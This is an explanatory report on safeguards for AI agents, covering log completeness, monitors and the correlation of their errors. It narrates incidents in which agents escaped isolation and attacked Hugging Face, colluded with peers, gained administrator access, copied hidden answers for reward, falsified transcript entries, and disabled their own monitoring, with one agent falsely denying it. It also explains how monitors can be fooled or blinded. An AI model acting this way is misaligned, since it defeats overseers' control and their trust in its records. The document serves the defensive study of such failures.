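The three conditions are necessary to support the firm's claim, but not sufficient. Even with an independent gateway, grants that name each file, and a complete signed log, the firm's agent could send email through an outside mail service that bypasses the gateway. The auditor therefore also needs evidence that no such route exists, perhaps from the network settings.

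Zhao and colleagues haven't tested their method, but they suggest doing so by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting fields or whole logs, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. In a similar test, Zhu and Chang committed in advance to 30 experimental runs, each of which had to end in a signed receipt. Their program confirmed that the records were complete when all the receipts were present, and returned "inconclusive" when they withheld one. It also gave the expected result on all 11 planted faults and raised no false alarms on 8 harmless variations. These small tests show that the logic works, but one operator held all the signing keys, so they don't show that the parties were independent.

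### "Every action is logged"

To check this claim, the auditor compares the agent's log with an independent list of what it should contain. Brömme expresses the result as

C = M / N,

where N is the number of events that should be in the log and M is the number of those that are. At the firm's gateway, N is 4 and M is 3, so C is 75%, assuming that the agent sent the fourth email. If the firm took N from the agent's own log instead, C would be 100% however many emails were missing, because a missing email would drop out of both numbers.

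A score of 100% against the gateway covers only email. The agent may also read internal files, call other services and run commands, and each of these needs its own independent record. Few firms have one for every kind of action, so they usually can't support a claim about "every action", though they could defend one about "every email that passed through our gateway in March". No set of records can rule out that the agent found a route they don't cover.

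### "The deployed agent is the one we documented"

An auditor who compares the agent's current configuration with its documentation can miss a change that has since been reversed. If the operator changed a tool on 10 March and changed it back on the 20th, an auditor checking on the 31st would see no difference. Zhao and colleagues therefore require each run's record to identify the model, the versions of the tool descriptions, and the versions of controls such as the approval gate. A single run with the wrong version contradicts the operator's claim.

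A model name alone would miss many important differences. Zhu and Chang's records include fingerprints of the prompts, data formats and enforcement code as well as the model. Their program checked an older experiment on the effect of a guardrail and found that the guarded and unguarded sellers had used different formats for their offers. The formats might have caused a difference that was attributed to the guardrail in the experiment's description.

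The harness usually writes these identifiers, and it could record the documented version while running another. To support the claim, the auditor needs identifiers from another source. For the harness and its controls, that source could be a hardware attestation, and for a rented model, it could be the provider's record of which version answered each request.

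## How a failure in one layer affects the others

A company could buy a robust model, write a sound payment policy and monitor every transfer, and still pay an attacker because one protection relied on something that another failed to provide. The layers depend on each other, so a failure often becomes visible in a different layer from the one that caused it.

### What each layer needs from the others

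A monitor can apply its rule without error and still fail if the rule is wrong, for example because it covers only single actions. OpenAI describes a model on a long task that got around a scanner through steps that each looked acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The model said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the scanner. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards to examine whole runs.

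A written policy in turn needs records. In Nian and colleagues' dependency map, everything else depends on the integrity of the evidence, and records of actions and their context make it possible to check policy. Suppose a Microsoft customer had a rule that only HR staff may ask Copilot about salary files. However clear the rule was, the customer could not have checked compliance using the empty log entries that Korman found.

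A component that the agent can't alter needs to record the agent's actions. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts for the evaluator METR. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, where the transcript showed one command but a different one had run. The falsified calls they found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones.

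The agents falsified these entries because they believed a program would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't running such a program, but expecting one gave the agents a reason to tamper with the record. An operator who adds a monitor should therefore protect the monitor's evidence at the same time.

A monitor that is itself a language model can share the weaknesses of the model it checks. The METR team had far too much text to read, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the team asked for a second review, another analysis agent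 suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. The team saw no sign that Sol was lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed a lie.

Model security needs permissions set outside the model. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. They joined in anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Once an agent disregards its instructions, only its permissions and the barriers around it limit what it can do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many research agents shared one credential for an internal software store. In June, agents had turned this ordinary access into administrator access.

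The model also depends on monitoring during training, because developers need records to see what they are rewarding. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from earlier training runs and found rewards for cheating that it had missed at the time. In one case, an agent had copied a hidden reference answer and received full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely. The gap in monitoring had contributed to a less trustworthy model, which left more misbehaviour for the other layers to catch.

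### Combining the error rates

It is tempting to calculate the strength of several layers by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose the company's agent completes 10,000 runs a day, attackers reach 1% of them, and the model obeys 5% of the attacks. These inputs are assumptions, and the rate for a current model could be far lower or higher depending on the attacker. They give

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 harmful attempts a day.

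In banking runs, Kekatos and colleagues found that the payee monitor flagged 70% of successful attacks and 24% of harmless runs. If the monitor is added at those rates and a gate holds every flagged payment, 30% of the five attempts, or 1.5 a day, still get through. The monitor also flags about 2,400 of the 9,900 runs that nobody attacked.

The same email might also plant a false record of the attacker's account. In the experiment with planted lines, this reversed 94% of the monitor's correct alarms. Of the 3.5 attempts that the monitor would have flagged, only about 0.2 would then remain flagged:

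| Per day | Evidence intact | Attack also corrupts the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 5 | 5 |
| Attempts flagged | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Attempts that pass | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Harmless runs flagged | about 2,400 | about 2,400 |

The number of attacks that get through more than triples, although the model is no weaker and the monitor's code has not changed. The company would probably not notice, because its daily alarms would fall by only about three out of 2,400. Nobody has tested how often a single email could deceive both a model and a monitor.

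The general formula is

P(model obeys and monitor misses) = P(model obeys) × P(monitor misses, given that the model obeyed).

The probability that an attack fools both the model and the monitor is the product of their separate error rates only if the two failures are independent, meaning that an attack that fools the model is no more likely than any other to fool the monitor. An attacker who knows about both will look for an attack that fools both, so a company has to test for independence instead of assuming it.

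The same reasoning applies to adding a second monitor. If it also catches 70% of attacks and its misses are independent of the first one's, only 0.45 attempts a day get through both. If it reads the same trace and checks for the same evidence, it may miss the same attacks, in which case 1.5 a day still get through. A second monitor helps much more if it uses another source, such as a list of approved payees that the agent can't edit.

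If a reviewer needs two minutes for each false alarm, the company would spend 80 hours a day reviewing 2,400 of them to find three or four real attacks. Reviewers with that workload would soon start approving payments without reading them, and the detection rate would drop well below 70%. If the model obeyed 0.5% of attacks instead of 5%, there would be only one harmful attempt every two days, but just as many false alarms. To reduce those, the company would need a more precise rule.

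### How a training penalty can hide evidence

A developer can accidentally weaken a monitor that reads a model's reasoning while trying to improve the model. Suppose that, during training, the developer penalises the model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to what it writes in its reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many without mentioning them. In both cases, fewer shortcuts appear in its reasoning, which looks like an improvement.

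If training teaches a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts but not to stop taking them, a monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning will miss some shortcuts it used to catch, even though the monitor itself hasn't changed. Anyone who judges the training by the monitor's alarms will see fewer of them and conclude that the training worked.

This matters for products that customers already use, such as the service in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which reviews an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The review is asynchronous, so the service can stop a conversation, but possibly only after a payment has gone out. OpenAI warns that the service can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The payee monitor doesn't read the reasoning, so a penalty of this kind would not impair its checks.

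In the Hugging Face case, the agents' written reasoning was unusually good evidence. They wrote explicitly about deceiving the test's scorer, and the METR team found that they didn't seem to try to falsify their reasoning. One explanation Wijk and colleagues consider is that OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning, so the models had not learned to adjust it for whoever might read it. If so, that is a good reason not to train on reasoning, since a later investigation may depend on it.

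### The break-in at Hugging Face

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages during the July test, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Several layers failed, and one of the first to fail was the response to an alarm. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to an earlier run of the same test. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the software store, and they took the store offline. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents reached the public internet again the next day.

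The monitor correctly raised an alarm on June 27, but nobody responded by stopping the work. OpenAI has since changed its procedure for the most severe alerts, and now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. This procedure is practical only if severe alerts are rare and usually right. If it were applied to the payee monitor, which raises 2,400 false alarms a day, the company's payments would be paused almost all the time.

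OpenAI had also switched off its production safeguards for the test, to measure what the models could do without them. It later found that its production harness and standing instructions can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. In a replay of the incident's records, a second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and a replay can't show what such persistent agents would have tried after a refusal.

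Matches between records that Hugging Face and OpenAI kept separately tied the attack to OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals, detected the attack, and that the company then reconstructed the events from a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20. The agents' files contained credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used.

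The records were less conclusive about what the agents had done inside OpenAI. The METR team couldn't query OpenAI's systems directly, so it worked from data that OpenAI supplied. The first set had about 285 transcripts. After the team pointed out that set's limits, OpenAI provided 1,196 more, with some overlap. To test completeness, the team picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Brömme recommends this kind of check, which compares a log with an independent list of what it should contain, in this case the board. But the board itself may not have been intact, because by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it.

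The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The team reconstructed approximate times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The approximate times were good enough for a timeline of the attack, but a rule such as "approval within the last five minutes" might be impossible to check with them.

The two investigations differ on the falsified tool calls. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues report that agents altered outputs in the transcripts the team received. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different copy, or if OpenAI had not observed the cases that the METR team found. But the METR team describes a specific altered entry, so an outsider shouldn't treat those transcripts as untouched. A log kept where the agents couldn't change it could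 have resolved the disagreement.

METR didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded both. Its report therefore doesn't independently explain why the June alarm didn't stop the run.

### Weakened monitoring and late reports

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents took routine instructions as permission, and one of them later denied weakening the monitoring. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the agents were working on internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't consider the cases its most severe.

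The models misjudged what they had permission to do, but the more basic failure was that a coding agent had enough access to change the monitoring of its own work. If changing the monitoring had required a separate credential, the same misjudgement would have produced only a failed attempt and a log entry.

OpenAI's records showed that the monitoring had changed and that the agent's denial was false, which nobody could have learned by asking the agent. The records didn't explain the behaviour, and Zorz (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the reason is still unknown. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of both cases.

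Late reporting can leave outsiders in the same position. Suppose a developer's agent breached a government's data portal, and the developer didn't tell the government for three months. The barriers around the agent would have failed first, and then the incident reporting procedure.

Such a breach would normally leave records in the developer's transcripts and the portal's access log, but a government that doesn't know about the breach won't know to check them. Evidence may also be deleted before a warning arrives. If the portal's operator deletes its access logs after 60 days and is warned after 90, it will have only the developer's account of what happened.

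### Which layer to put first

Companies have limited money and staff, and researchers disagree about where to start. Nian and colleagues would start with records, because nobody can be held to account for actions that can't be reconstructed. A company can improve its rules later and apply them to old logs, but it can't add fields it never recorded. Nian and colleagues also report 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects, which suggests that even the basic conditions for trustworthy records are often missing. But a log doesn't stop an attack. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack on its systems, and the attackers still got into production.

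Blocking is the first priority for anyone who worries mainly about irreversible actions. A gate that checks actions before they reach the bank works whichever model the company uses and whatever the model has read, and it prevents the loss instead of recording it. But a gate can only apply the rule it has, and a rule with many false alarms may stop the agent from doing its job. The verifier-tax study found low rates of safe task completion, which are another reason for caution, although they don't prove that blocking was the cause.

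The daily calculation gives a good reason to start with the model. If the model obeys a tenth as many attacks, the number that get through falls from 1.5 to 0.15 when the monitor's evidence is intact, and from 4.8 to 0.48 when the attacker has corrupted it. No other single improvement in the example helps equally in both cases. A better model also does less of the harm that structural rules can't detect. But a rare failure can still do serious harm if the agent has broad permissions, and many companies share the same few models, so a new attack can work against all of them at once. Most companies also can't retrain the model they rent.

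Dantas and colleagues consider specification the bottleneck, which is a reason to start with the written rule. Monitors and auditors can do little until the company has decided what its agent may do. The strongest evidence against this order is the July agents, which had a clear instruction, discussed it at length and worked hard to get around it. A company can also begin logging before its policy is finished and use the log to find out which situations the policy has to cover.

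These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different organisations. A developer can reduce attacks on every customer by improving the model, so it has good reason to start there. A company that rents the model should probably start with narrow permissions and a log that the agent can't alter. Both work with any model and without a complete policy, and both need to be in place before any money is lost. The company can then write rules for the actions that are hardest to undo, and block actions automatically only where there are few enough false alarms for people to handle.

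OpenAI's lesson from July was to use several overlapping controls and never assume that any one of them is fully robust. OpenAI specifies that the controls must be independent, which is the part that takes the most resources. Two monitors that read the same log, or a monitor and an agent that run on the same model, may fail together even if they are listed as separate controls.
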